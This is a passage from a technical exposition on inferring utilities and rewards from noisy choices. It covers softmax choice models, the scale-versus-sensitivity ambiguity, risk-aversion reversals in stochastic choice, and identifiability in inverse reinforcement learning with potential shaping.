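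In the first experiment, 85 students each received 47 cards. Each card showed one person's choice from one to five bags, and the chosen bag always contained a sweet labelled X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For 42 of the students, the bags contained electric shocks to different parts of the body instead of sweets, and these students ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

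Choosing X alone over a bag of four other sweets is strong evidence of liking X, and raises X's average utility in the model from 4 to 5.73. Almost anyone would choose a bag with X and three other sweets over a single sweet, so that choice leaves the average at 4.00. With shocks, choosing X over four other shocks reveals nothing. The rank correlation between the model and the students' average rankings was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

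Jern and colleagues also tested a simpler model that used only the probability of the choice if X were the person's favourite, ignoring the choice's overall probability. Its correlations were negative, −0.51 and −0.28. Under this model, taking the only bag on offer is very strong evidence that X is the favourite, because a person with one option is certain to take it.

The rival theory in social psychology is that people rely on simple features of a choice, such as how many sweets the person turned down. Jern and colleagues fitted a regression on ten such features to some of the cards and tested it on others. Its average correlation was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for their own model on the same test cards. The evidence for their model is weaker for shocks, where a regression designed to avoid overfitting reached 0.88, and a single feature fitted the rankings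 of 21 of the 39 remaining participants better than the model did. Replacing the model's softmax rule with normal errors gave correlations of 0.97 and 0.90, so the experiment also could not distinguish between the two noise rules.

The second experiment repeated and extended a 1974 study by the psychologist Darren Newtson. Jern and colleagues showed 160 people, twenty in each of eight conditions, two other people's choices and asked which of the two liked X more. In the case Newtson could not explain, Lee takes a bag with X and A over two other bags of two sweets, while Rachel takes X alone over two single sweets. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more, but Rachel's choice can only be due to X. Under the model, Rachel is slightly more likely to be the one who likes X more, and the participants also favoured her. Their answers leaned the way the model predicted in all eight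 conditions, but the experiment was too small to show whether the strength of their judgements matched the model's predictions.

The third experiment bears most directly on noise. Thirty people compared eight pairs of choice records. An observer who assumes error-free choice would treat the two records in each pair as equally good evidence that the chooser likes X. In some pairs, one person had made a choice once and the other had made the same choice several times. In all eight pairs, the participants thought the record favoured by the softmax model was stronger evidence, so they evidently did not expect others to choose without error. All the choosers in these experiments were hypothetical, so the results show how people draw such inferences but not how often those inferences are right.

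### Scale against sensitivity

The calculations above set β to 5 and the difference between home and the sea to 1. Suppose a second observer describes the same agent with the utility function au + b, where a is positive, and divides β by a. The exponent in the softmax rule becomes

(β/a) × (a × EU(i) + b) = β × EU(i) + βb/a.

The last term is the same for every option, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels and leaves every choice probability unchanged. The probabilities are also unchanged under Thurstone's rule if the observer multiplies every σ by a. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves the softmax version and removes the ambiguity by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1.

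No amount of data can therefore separate the scale of the utilities from the sensitivity. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, who study the same problem in two-player games, give the intuition that a careful player with little at stake behaves just like a careless one with a lot at stake. Only the product is identifiable. For two options the softmax rule gives it directly:

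ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × (EU₁ − EU₂).

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that the agent takes the first option, which an observer can estimate by counting how often the agent takes each option. If we divide the log-odds for one pair of options by the log-odds for another, β cancels and leaves a ratio of utility differences. Such ratios stay the same when the zero and unit of utility change.

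One way to deal with the ambiguity is to measure utility in units of noise. Thurstone proposed using the spread of a judge's perceptions of one standard specimen as the natural unit of a psychological scale, and took the position of one specimen as its arbitrary zero. Economists do something similar when they set the scale parameter of a logit model to 1. Bierlaire describes this as common practice in *Note on the scale parameter*, but warns that the parameter still exists even though the data don't identify it, and that this matters when applying the model in a particular context. With the parameter set to 1, a utility difference of 5 between two outcomes means that the agent takes the better one 99.3% of the time. If the agent is tired and makes more mistakes, all the measured differences shrink, even if its preferences are the same.

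Jern and colleagues leave β out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. Their prior for the utilities therefore also determines how error-prone they assume people are, and doubling both its mean and its standard deviation would have the same effect as doubling β. They varied the mean from 0.5 to 24 and the standard deviation from 0.25 to 16, one at a time, with little effect on how well the model matched the students' rankings. These settings may matter more to an observer who wants the probability of a particular hypothesis, and not just a ranking of the evidence.

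### Ten choices and two answers

Suppose there are four outcomes, low, medium, high and top (L, M, H and T), and the observer has two hypotheses about the agent, each with a prior probability of 0.5:

| | L | M | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 10 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The agent chooses ten times between M and a coin flip between L and H, and it takes M every time. The observer uses the softmax rule with β = 5 for both hypotheses.

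As written, the utilities of L and H differ by 1 under both hypotheses. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5, and the utility of M is higher by 0.3 under hypothesis 1 and by 0.1 under hypothesis 2. The probability of choosing M is 0.818 under hypothesis 1 and 0.622 under hypothesis 2. The probability of ten choices of M is then 0.818¹⁰ = 0.133 under hypothesis 1 and 0.622¹⁰ = 0.0087 under hypothesis 2, so the posterior probability of hypothesis 1 is 0.133 / (0.133 + 0.0087) = 0.94.

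A second observer scales every utility function so that its best and worst outcomes differ by 1. Hypothesis 2 already has that range. The utilities in hypothesis 1 become 0, 0.08, 0.1 and 1, which represent the same preferences. But M's utility now exceeds the expected utility of the coin flip by only 0.03, so the probability of choosing M falls to 0.537. The probability of ten such choices is 0.0020, and the posterior probability of hypothesis 1 is 0.19.

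| | Probability of M under hypothesis 1 | Probability of M under hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 1 after ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between L and H set to 1 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.94 |
| Full range set to 1 | 0.537 | 0.622 | 0.19 |
| Error-free choice | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The observers saw the same choices and considered the same preferences, with the same prior and β. They disagree because of an outcome, T, that was never on offer. An observer who assumes error-free choice stays at 0.5 whatever the unit, because both hypotheses predict M every time. An observer who assumes a fixed error rate also stays at 0.5, because then only the order of the options matters.

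When the observer uses a common β for all hypotheses, the choice of unit becomes a claim about how often the agent would make mistakes. The first observer expects the agent to choose H over L 99.3% of the time under either hypothesis. The second expects it to choose its best outcome over its worst 99.3% of the time under either hypothesis, and therefore to choose H over L only 62% of the time under hypothesis 1. The observers can test these predictions by offering the agent a choice between H and L.

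Testing it does not help an observer who keeps β fixed. Suppose the agent takes H over L ten times out of ten. The second observer, still using β = 5 and the full range, would lower the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.19 to 0.002. But both preference relations rank H above L, so the choice between H and L doesn't distinguish them. The ten choices only show that an agent with the first set of preferences must be more sensitive than the second observer assumed.

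### Ways to set the unit

The observer could give each hypothesis its own β, with a prior over β. Suppose that, with the gap between L and H set to 1, β is equally likely to be 5 or 50 under each hypothesis. A β of 50 makes the ten choices nearly certain under both hypotheses, and the posterior probability of hypothesis 1 is 0.55 instead of 0.94. If the observer then rescales hypothesis 1 to have a range of 1 and multiplies its possible values of β by ten, the probability is still 0.55. But if the observer rescales the utilities and keeps 5 and 50 as the possible values, the probability is 0.13. A separate β therefore removes the dependence on the unit only if the prior for β changes along with the unit. The observer still has to decide how error-prone an agent with each set of preferences would be.

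Better questions can make that decision matter less. If the agent is offered a choice between M and a gamble with a 70% chance of H and a 30% chance of L, it prefers M under hypothesis 1 and the gamble under hypothesis 2. So for any positive values of β, it picks M more than half the time under hypothesis 1 and less than half the time under hypothesis 2. The ten original choices were poor evidence because the same option was better under both hypotheses, which differed only in how often they predicted the agent would choose the worse one.

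The same ambiguity affects comparisons between people. If one traveller responds more strongly than another to price, time and comfort, she may care more about all three, or she may be less influenced by things the researcher did not record. The data cannot separate such differences in scale from other differences in taste, so Hess and Train (2017) criticise published studies that claim to have measured them separately.

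A fixed normalisation is simpler. Virk and colleagues assume the vector of weights in a player's payoffs has a known length. Their method estimates the ratio of the weights to the noise, then uses the known length to separate the two. If the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the noise estimate is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights are unaffected. In a simulated game with twenty actions per player, these relative sizes remained accurate even when the assumed length was ten times too large or too small. This works because the method estimates the noise from the data. The two observers of the ten choices had problems because they fixed both the normalisation and β.

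A third option is to measure β on choices where the stakes are known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that β cannot be identified without such a calibration. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people guiding a robot across a grid of coloured squares, where each colour was worth a certain number of points. They estimated β from the mistakes a simulated person made when giving feedback on four known sets of points, then inferred an unknown set from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, this led to much better choices than the usual default of β = 1, and nearly as good as those made using the true β.

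Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because a high value makes the observer treat mistaken choices as strong evidence. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Lowering β makes the observer more cautious. In the ten-choice example with the gap between L and H set to 1, lowering β from 5 to 1 reduces the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.94 to 0.71.

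Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. The ten choices are a counterexample, because an error-free agent with the second set of preferences would take M every time, yet hypothesis 1 has the higher likelihood at β = 5. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax rule, which also depends on the reward function. The unit can therefore mislead the observer even when the agent makes no mistakes.

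Seven people then took part in a study on a similar grid. For each of five known sets of points, they gave five demonstrations, using controls that sometimes slipped, and answered five questions about which of two paths was better. Calibrating β improved the researchers' inferences from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost without error. One β for all of a person's behaviour would therefore have been wrong for at least one of the two tasks. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a different β for each comparison, depending on how reliable the answer is likely to be.

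As Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, calibration requires the researcher to give someone a known goal, which may be difficult outside a laboratory. It also assumes that people choose as carefully when an experimenter assigns them points as when they pursue things they want for themselves. If they are more careful when pursuing their own goals, the measured β will be too low.

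## Comparing attitudes to risk under noisy choice

Economists face the problem of the unit whenever they use noisy choices to judge which of two people is more cautious with money. Suppose Anne chooses $8 for certain over a coin flip between $4 and $12 60% of the time, and Bob does so 57% of the time. Anne may dislike risk more than Bob does, or she may dislike it less and make fewer mistakes. An observer has the same difficulty in choosing between two hypotheses about a single agent when the agent is more cautious under one than under the other.

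### Risk aversion as curvature

An agent is risk-averse if it would rather have a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble. For a VNM agent, this means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that the agent likes exactly as much as the gamble. One agent is more risk-averse than another if its certainty equivalents are never higher and sometimes lower than the other agent's.

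The usual measure of the bend at a sum x is −u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Multiplying utility by a constant multiplies both, so the ratio doesn't depend on the unit. A more risk-averse agent has a ratio at least as high at every sum. Most studies use one of two families of functions, each with a single coefficient a:

CRRA: u(x) = (x^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a), or ln x if a = 1

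CARA: u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a

CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion, because multiplying every payoff by the same number never changes which option the agent prefers. CARA stands for constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same sum to every payoff never changes the agent's preference. In both families, a higher coefficient means more risk aversion. The coin flip between $4 and $12 has a certainty equivalent of $7.14 for a CRRA agent with a coefficient of 0.8, and $7.68 for one with a coefficient of 0.3.

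### More curvature, smaller gaps

Under the softmax rule, a more risk-averse agent can be more likely to take a gamble, although one would expect the opposite. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. CRRA agents with a coefficient above 0.19 prefer the $5. With β = 1, an agent with a coefficient of 0.75 takes the gamble 22% of the time, compared with 33% for a coefficient of 2 and 44% for a coefficient of 5.

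This happens because the CRRA formula fixes the unit of utility so that the function's slope, x^(−a), equals 1 at $1 for every coefficient a. At $5 the slope is 0.30 for a coefficient of 0.75, but only 0.04 for a coefficient of 2. For a very risk-averse agent, the differences in utility between sums well above $1 are therefore tiny, and the softmax rule makes choices between them almost random.

An observer who saw an agent take this gamble a third of the time, and assumed β = 1, could not tell a coefficient of 0.32 from a coefficient of 2. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this problem is general. With CRRA or CARA utility, whenever less risk-averse agents prefer one of two lotteries and more risk-averse agents prefer the other, there is a coefficient beyond which the predicted probability of choosing the riskier lottery rises with risk aversion. This holds for any rule that adds independent,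 identically distributed errors to the expected utilities. The turning point need not be extreme. It is 0.49 for a question in a survey of Danish adults, which asked them to choose between an even chance of 4,500 or 50 kroner and an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000.

The unit of currency matters too. Suppose an observer thinks that an agent's CRRA coefficient is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3, and assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The agent then chooses $8 over the coin flip between $4 and $12 all ten times. The probability of the less risk-averse hypothesis stays at 0.50 if the observer enters the payoffs in dollars, but rises to 0.98 if the observer enters them in cents. Multiplying the payoffs by 100 multiplies the utility gaps by 100^(1−a), which is 2.5 for a coefficient of 0.8 and 25 for a coefficient of 0.3. As in the example of ten choices, the new unit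 changes only the assumed error rates.

### Two early remedies

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox drew attention to such anomalies in 2008, and in 2011 proposed a remedy called contextual utility. It divides the difference in expected utility by the utility range of the menu:

(EU(S) − EU(R)) / (u(z_max) − u(z_min)),

where z_max and z_min are the largest and smallest payoffs in either lottery. The zero and the unit cancel. The first observer of the ten choices in effect did the same by setting the gap between L and H to 1. On the scale from $4 to $12, the utility of $8 is 0.605 for a coefficient of 0.8 and 0.539 for a coefficient of 0.3. It lies 0.105 and 0.039 above the coin flip, and these figures stay the same in cents or at triple the stakes.

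Contextual utility works when the safer and riskier lotteries share the same three possible payoffs and the same average. Only the middle payoff's utility can then vary, and it rises with risk aversion. With more payoffs, contextual utility can fail, as Apesteguia and Ballester show. A later example, from *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024), compares an even chance of 4 or 7 with a lottery in which 2, 3, 8 and 10 are equally likely. The rescaled gap in favour of the first lottery rises to 0.267 at a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5.5, then falls back towards 0.25. The decline is small and affects only extremely cautious agents.

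Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the noise to the coefficient instead of the utilities. In a random-parameter model, the agent draws a new coefficient for each choice from a distribution around its typical value, then picks the best option without error. It takes the gamble over the $5 whenever the coefficient is below 0.19, regardless of the scale of utility, so an agent with a higher typical value takes the gamble less often.

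The drawback is that the model allows no mistakes about options whose ranking is the same under every coefficient the agent can draw. An agent that draws only positive coefficients never takes the coin flip over the $8, and no agent ever takes a smaller sum over a larger one. People occasionally do such things, so researchers add a small probability that the agent picks the opposite of what it meant to.

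The estimates depend on the model. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted one CRRA coefficient to the answers of all 253 people in the Danish survey and got 0.66 with the softmax model on expected utility and 0.75 with the random-parameter model. For the most risk-averse fifth of the participants, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. Apesteguia and Ballester attribute the difference to bias in the softmax model. But Keffert and Schweizer got 0.68 when they fitted contextual utility to the same answers. Under contextual utility, more risk-averse people always choose the safer lottery more often on these questions, so the anomaly cannot explain the whole difference.

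### Reversals that no amount of noise removes

In all these comparisons, agents with different coefficients had the same noise. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) show in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that it is not enough to estimate each person's noise separately so that it can offset the scale of the utility function. They call one lottery riskier than another if it is the other lottery plus extra risk that averages zero. A reversal occurs when the more risk-averse of two agents chooses the safer lottery less often than the other agent does.

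In the main example, Anne has a CRRA coefficient of 0.8 and normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.5, while Bob has a coefficient of 0.3 and a variance of 1. Anne is therefore more risk-averse and less error-prone. The table shows how often each takes the sure sum, first at the original stakes and then with every payoff tripled.

| Sure sum against coin flip | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
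|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 against $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 against $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 against $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne takes the sure sum more often than Bob at the original stakes, but less often at triple the stakes. Tripling the payoffs multiplies Anne's utility gaps by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16, while the noise stays the same. Bob starts to take the sure sum more often than Anne once the payoffs reach 1.96, 1.65 and 1.16 times their original size in the three rows. An observer who fitted the same model to only the tripled-stakes choices would still conclude that Anne is more risk-averse, although Bob takes the sure sum more often on every question.

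If Anne's choices are even less noisy, the switch still happens, but at larger payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by k multiplies the ratio of Bob's utility gap to Anne's by k^0.5, so for large enough k that ratio exceeds any fixed ratio between their noise levels.

In their main theorem, Sung and Wincelberg prove that when A is more risk-averse than B, reversals occur under every possible choice of noise for the two agents if and only if the ratio u_B″(x)/u_A″(x) has no upper bound. The second derivatives matter because they determine the utility gaps in small gambles. If an agent chooses between x for certain and a coin flip between x − h and x + h, the options' expected utilities differ by roughly ½h² times the size of u″(x). The ratio is therefore approximately B's utility gap divided by A's for small gambles around x. It equals (b/a)x^(a−b) for CRRA utility and (b/a)e^((a−b)x) for CARA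 utility, where a and b are A's and B's coefficients of risk aversion and a > b. Both expressions grow without limit as x increases. With Anne and Bob's noise, small gambles produce reversals around any sum above about $14.

If the ratio never exceeds some number k, then k·u_A − u_B is concave (it never bends upwards). For every pair of a safer and a riskier option, k times A's utility gap is then at least as large as B's, so there are no reversals if A's noise is at most 1/k of B's.

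The theorem also covers noise that varies from menu to menu, as long as similar menus have similar noise. A fixed error rate does not meet this condition, because the probability of choosing an option jumps as soon as it becomes the better one. A fixed error rate avoids reversals if the more risk-averse agent has the lower rate, but only because the rate does not depend on how much is at stake.

The impossibility depends on unlimited payoffs. If no payoff exceeds $66, the largest in the tripled table, the ratio for Anne and Bob is at most 3.05. Reversals would then not occur if the standard deviation of Anne's noise were less than about a third of Bob's, but in the example it is 71% of Bob's. An observer working within a known range of payoffs can check whether the estimated noise levels allow reversals, but cannot safely apply the same model to much larger sums.

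### Measuring the gap in money

Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, it seems natural to add the noise instead to certainty equivalents, which are in dollars. This removes the reversals in the table. With CRRA utility, tripling the payoffs triples every certainty equivalent. The sure $24 is then worth $2.58 more to Anne than the coin flip between $12 and $36, and $0.96 more to Bob.

But Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals appear elsewhere. Suppose the safer lottery pays $800 with probability 1% and $10 otherwise, and the riskier one replaces the $800 with a coin flip between $400 and $1,200. The certainty equivalents now differ by about 3 cents for Anne and 9 cents for Bob, so with equal noise Bob chooses the safer lottery more often. Both lotteries are worth only a little more than $10 to either agent, so converting the small utility gaps into money effectively divides them by the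 slope of the utility function near $10, which is just another choice of unit. The effect of larger prizes would again exceed any difference in noise.

Sung and Wincelberg recommend changing the family of utility functions. One option is to fix two functions, f and g, with f the more concave, and let agents differ only in the weight w in w·f + (1 − w)·g. If f and g are the CRRA functions with coefficients 0.8 and 0.3, and two agents have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio of second derivatives never exceeds 4. Reversals then cannot occur at any stakes if the first agent's noise level is at most a quarter of the second's. Another option is a family in which −u″/u′ equals 1/(c + dx) and agents differ only in c.

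These families avoid the problem by limiting how much agents can differ. As the payoffs grow, g dominates the weighted sum, and everyone with a weight below 1 comes to behave like an agent with a coefficient of 0.3. Sung and Wincelberg show that an agent with a lower weight has the same preferences as one with a higher weight whose payoffs are all larger by some factor. An observer who expects some people to remain much more cautious than others about very large sums would not want to use these families.

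### Whether every reversal is a fault

Keffert and Schweizer argue that the ban on reversals is too strict. Suppose one lottery pays $4 or $10 with equal probability, and another replaces the $10 with a coin flip between $8 and $12. Every risk-averse agent prefers the first. One measure of the strength of that preference is the compensating premium, the amount that must be added to every payoff in the second lottery to make it as good as the first. For CRRA agents with coefficients of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5, the premium is about 4, 6, 4 and 1 cents. An extremely cautious agent is nearly indifferent because it cares mainly about the worst payoff, which is $4 in both lotteries. A model in which people make more mistakes when their preferences are weaker should show a reversal here.

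They therefore require more risk-averse agents to choose the safer lottery more often only where the premium rises with risk aversion. It does so in every choice between a sure sum and a gamble. With CRRA or CARA utility, it also rises in choices between two-payoff lotteries with the same probabilities, which many experiments use.

The weaker requirement allows the reversal involving the 1% chance of $800, because the premium there is smaller for Anne than for Bob. It does not allow the reversals in the table, which all involve a sure sum, so both papers count those as a fault of adding noise to CRRA expected utilities. The papers disagree about cases like the lottery with $4 in common. Sung and Wincelberg want a model in which the more risk-averse agent can still choose the safer option more often in such cases, and they cite experimental evidence that more risk-averse people do choose the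 riskier of two such lotteries less often. Keffert and Schweizer reply, in effect, that such a pair of lotteries is a poor way to measure risk aversion.

Keffert and Schweizer also proposed adding the noise to the compensating premium, and compared this model with four others on the Danish data. Each of the 253 participants had answered 24 or 40 questions about pairs of two-payoff lotteries. Keffert and Schweizer estimated a CRRA coefficient for each person, first letting the noise level vary between people and then using the same level for everyone. The table shows how many people's answers each model fitted best, with a tie counted for every model involved.

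| Noise added to | Individual noise | Same noise for all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 99 | 32 |
| Certainty equivalent | 60 | 63 |
| Compensating premium | 104 | 47 |
| Risk coefficient (random-parameter model) | 102 | 51 |
| Expected utility divided by the menu's range | 68 | 60 |

No model is clearly best, and with individual noise levels all five gave similar coefficients for most people. Only the expected-utility model with the same noise level for everyone clearly failed. It compressed all the coefficients into the range from −1 to 1, and for 164 people its estimate differed by more than 0.2 from the estimate with individual noise. In each of the other four models, the two estimates were within 0.2 of each other for at least 199 people. Individual noise levels therefore solved most of the practical problem on these questions, although they cannot prevent reversals at other stakes.

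Certainty equivalents caused a subtler problem in estimating one participant's risk aversion. This person answered three of the four sets of questions like someone with a coefficient above 1.16, and the fourth like someone with a coefficient between 0.15 and 0.65. With the same noise for everyone, the premium and random-parameter models estimated a coefficient near 1. The certainty-equivalent model had one likelihood peak near 1 and a higher one at 3.23, because on some questions the model predicts similar choices for moderately and extremely cautious people.

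### Ranking two agents

How often Anne and Bob take the $8 does not show which of them is more risk-averse. If the standard deviation of Bob's noise were halved, he would take the $8 in 63% of choices instead of 57%, which is more often than Anne does, even though his preferences would be the same.

An observer could compare Anne and Bob better by asking a question on which they would disagree if they made no mistakes, as with the two hypotheses in the example of ten choices. The coin flip between $4 and $12 is worth $7.14 to Anne and $7.68 to Bob, so the observer could offer each of them a choice between the flip and $7.40 for certain. Anne would then take the sure sum more than half the time and Bob less than half, whether the noise applies to expected utilities, certainty equivalents or premiums. The same is true of a random-parameter model if the drawn coefficient is equally likely to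 fall above or below its typical value.

If both agents have CRRA utility, this one gamble is enough to rank them for all gambles. Without that assumption, it shows only who is more cautious about this gamble. Anne might be more cautious than Bob with small sums and less cautious with large ones, in which case neither is more risk-averse overall.

Such close questions also need a lot of data. With the noise levels in the example, Anne would take the $7.40 53% of the time and Bob 44%. The observer would need about 240 answers from each of them for the expected difference between these rates to be twice its standard error.

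## Behaviour over many steps

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, where the left-hand button leads to room X and the right-hand one to room Y. It always presses the right-hand button. The agent may like pressing that button or being in room Y, and both explanations fit everything it has done. They predict different choices only if someone swaps the wires, so that the left-hand button leads to Y. An agent that likes the right-hand button will then keep pressing it and end up in X, while an agent that likes room Y will switch to the left-hand button.

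In the earlier examples, the observer knew which outcomes each option could lead to and only had to work out their utilities. In a longer task, the agent may value an action both for itself and for what it leads to, and its behaviour reflects both.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, such as rooms, and a set of actions, such as buttons. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s, and it does not depend on anything that happened earlier. A reward function gives a number for each step. The agent values a whole history by the discounted sum of its rewards,

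r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

A policy gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each action if the agent is noisy. In reinforcement learning, a machine looks for a policy with a high expected discounted sum of rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the policy, usually knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and tries to infer the reward function.

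In the terms used so far, each history is an outcome, its discounted sum is its utility, and each policy produces a lottery over histories. In this model, a history's utility is a sum with one term per step. As with Bacchus and Grove's ten yes-or-no features, this assumption greatly reduces the number of unknowns but excludes many possible preferences.

In the example, suppose γ is 0.9 and rooms X and Y both contain the two buttons. From either room, the left-hand button leads to X and the right-hand button leads to Y. Under the room hypothesis, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it begins in Y and 0 for each step it begins in X. Under the button hypothesis, it gets 0.9 for each press of the right-hand button and 0 for each press of the left.

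### When a policy is optimal

In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked how to recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour. In machine learning, the usual starting point is *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which describes all the reward functions for which a known policy is optimal.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the actions in each state are numbered so that the agent always takes action 1. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1. Let V be the list of state values, where a state's value is the expected discounted sum of rewards starting from it. Each state's value equals its reward plus the discount factor γ times the average value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

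The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, which means that P₁V ≥ PₐV for every action a. The reward in the current state does not appear, because the agent gets it whatever it does. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a and in every state.

Like the earlier inequalities for choices between lotteries, these are linear in the unknowns, and a constant reward function satisfies all of them. In the two-room example, they reduce to R(Y) ≥ R(X). The method assumes that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out the button hypothesis in advance.

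To choose one solution, Ng and Russell look for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This requires a cap on the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the margin.

### Potential shaping

The two hypotheses about the buttons are related in a way that explains why the agent's behaviour cannot separate them. Take any function φ of the state, called a potential, and add

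γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a history that begins in s₀, the added terms come to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = −φ(s₀).

The γφ(s₁) term cancels with the −γφ(s₁) that follows it, and later terms cancel in the same way. If φ is bounded, only the first term, −φ(s₀), remains. The change therefore adds the same constant to the utility of every history that starts in s₀, so the agent's preferences among those histories, and among lotteries over them, stay the same. In a task that stops after a fixed number of steps, this also holds if φ is zero at the end.

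For a given starting state s₀, potential shaping is thus one of the positive affine transformations described earlier, with the constant −φ(s₀). Unlike before, the constant can differ between starting states, but this doesn't affect the choices of an agent that chooses only its actions and not where it starts.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied shaping, which gives machines extra rewards during training to help them learn faster. They showed that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies, and traced some well-known failures of extra rewards to terms that did not have this form. Conversely, they proved that without further assumptions about the decision process, any change other than potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look best. According to the online notes *Reward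 Shaping*, Evan Porteus published a similar invariance result in 1975.

In the two-room example, set φ(Y) = 1 and φ(X) = 0 and apply the shaping to the room reward:

| Room and button | Next room | Room reward | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, left | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X, right | Y | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y, left | X | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Y, right | Y | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The last column is the button reward. An agent that starts in Y and always presses the right-hand button gets a total of 10 under the room reward and 9 under the button reward. If it always presses the left-hand button, it gets 1 and 0 respectively. The difference between the two policies is 9 under both rewards.

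The shaped reward can be written as 0.9 for each step that ends in Y, or as 0.9 for each press of the right-hand button. The two forms are equivalent until someone swaps the wires. After that, the first form still describes an agent that likes the room and correctly predicts that it will change buttons, while the second wrongly predicts that it will keep pressing the right-hand button. The second form fails because the shaping term depends on where an action leads. A table with one number for each state and action stores that term as it was under the old wiring, so it no longer telescopes in the new environment.

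### What a noisy policy reveals

An error-free policy is compatible with even more reward functions than potential shaping alone would allow. If the agent always presses the right-hand button, the reward for doing so could be any positive number, and it could be different in the two rooms. A noisy policy contains more information, because the odds of each action depend on how much better it is than the alternatives.

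To apply the softmax choice rule to a longer task, replace an option's expected utility with the value of taking an action and then continuing:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state),

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), where the sum is over all actions a′,

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The last formula is a smoothed maximum that accounts for the agent's future noise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that economists and machine-learning researchers reached this model separately. Economists assume that a random Gumbel error affects the appeal of each action at each step, as in the softmax derivation above. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Both models give the same action probabilities, so they cannot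 be distinguished by observing behaviour.

The second and third formulas imply that ln π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Substituting the first formula for Q(s, a) and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

If the observer knows β, the policy determines the first term. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V could be any function. If we calculate the rewards with any function v in place of V, and try v as the value function, then Q(s, a) is v(s) + (1/β) ln π(a | s). The smoothed maximum of Q(s, a) over the actions is v(s), because the probabilities sum to 1. So v is the value function for these rewards, and the softmax rule gives back the observed policy.

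Any two rewards that explain the same softmax policy therefore differ by a potential shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already proved this for the economic model in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results from finite sets of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones.

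Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. With two rooms, the free numbers are v(X) and v(Y). Raising both by the same amount only adds a constant to all the rewards. The gap between them determines how much of the button's appeal comes from the room it leads to.

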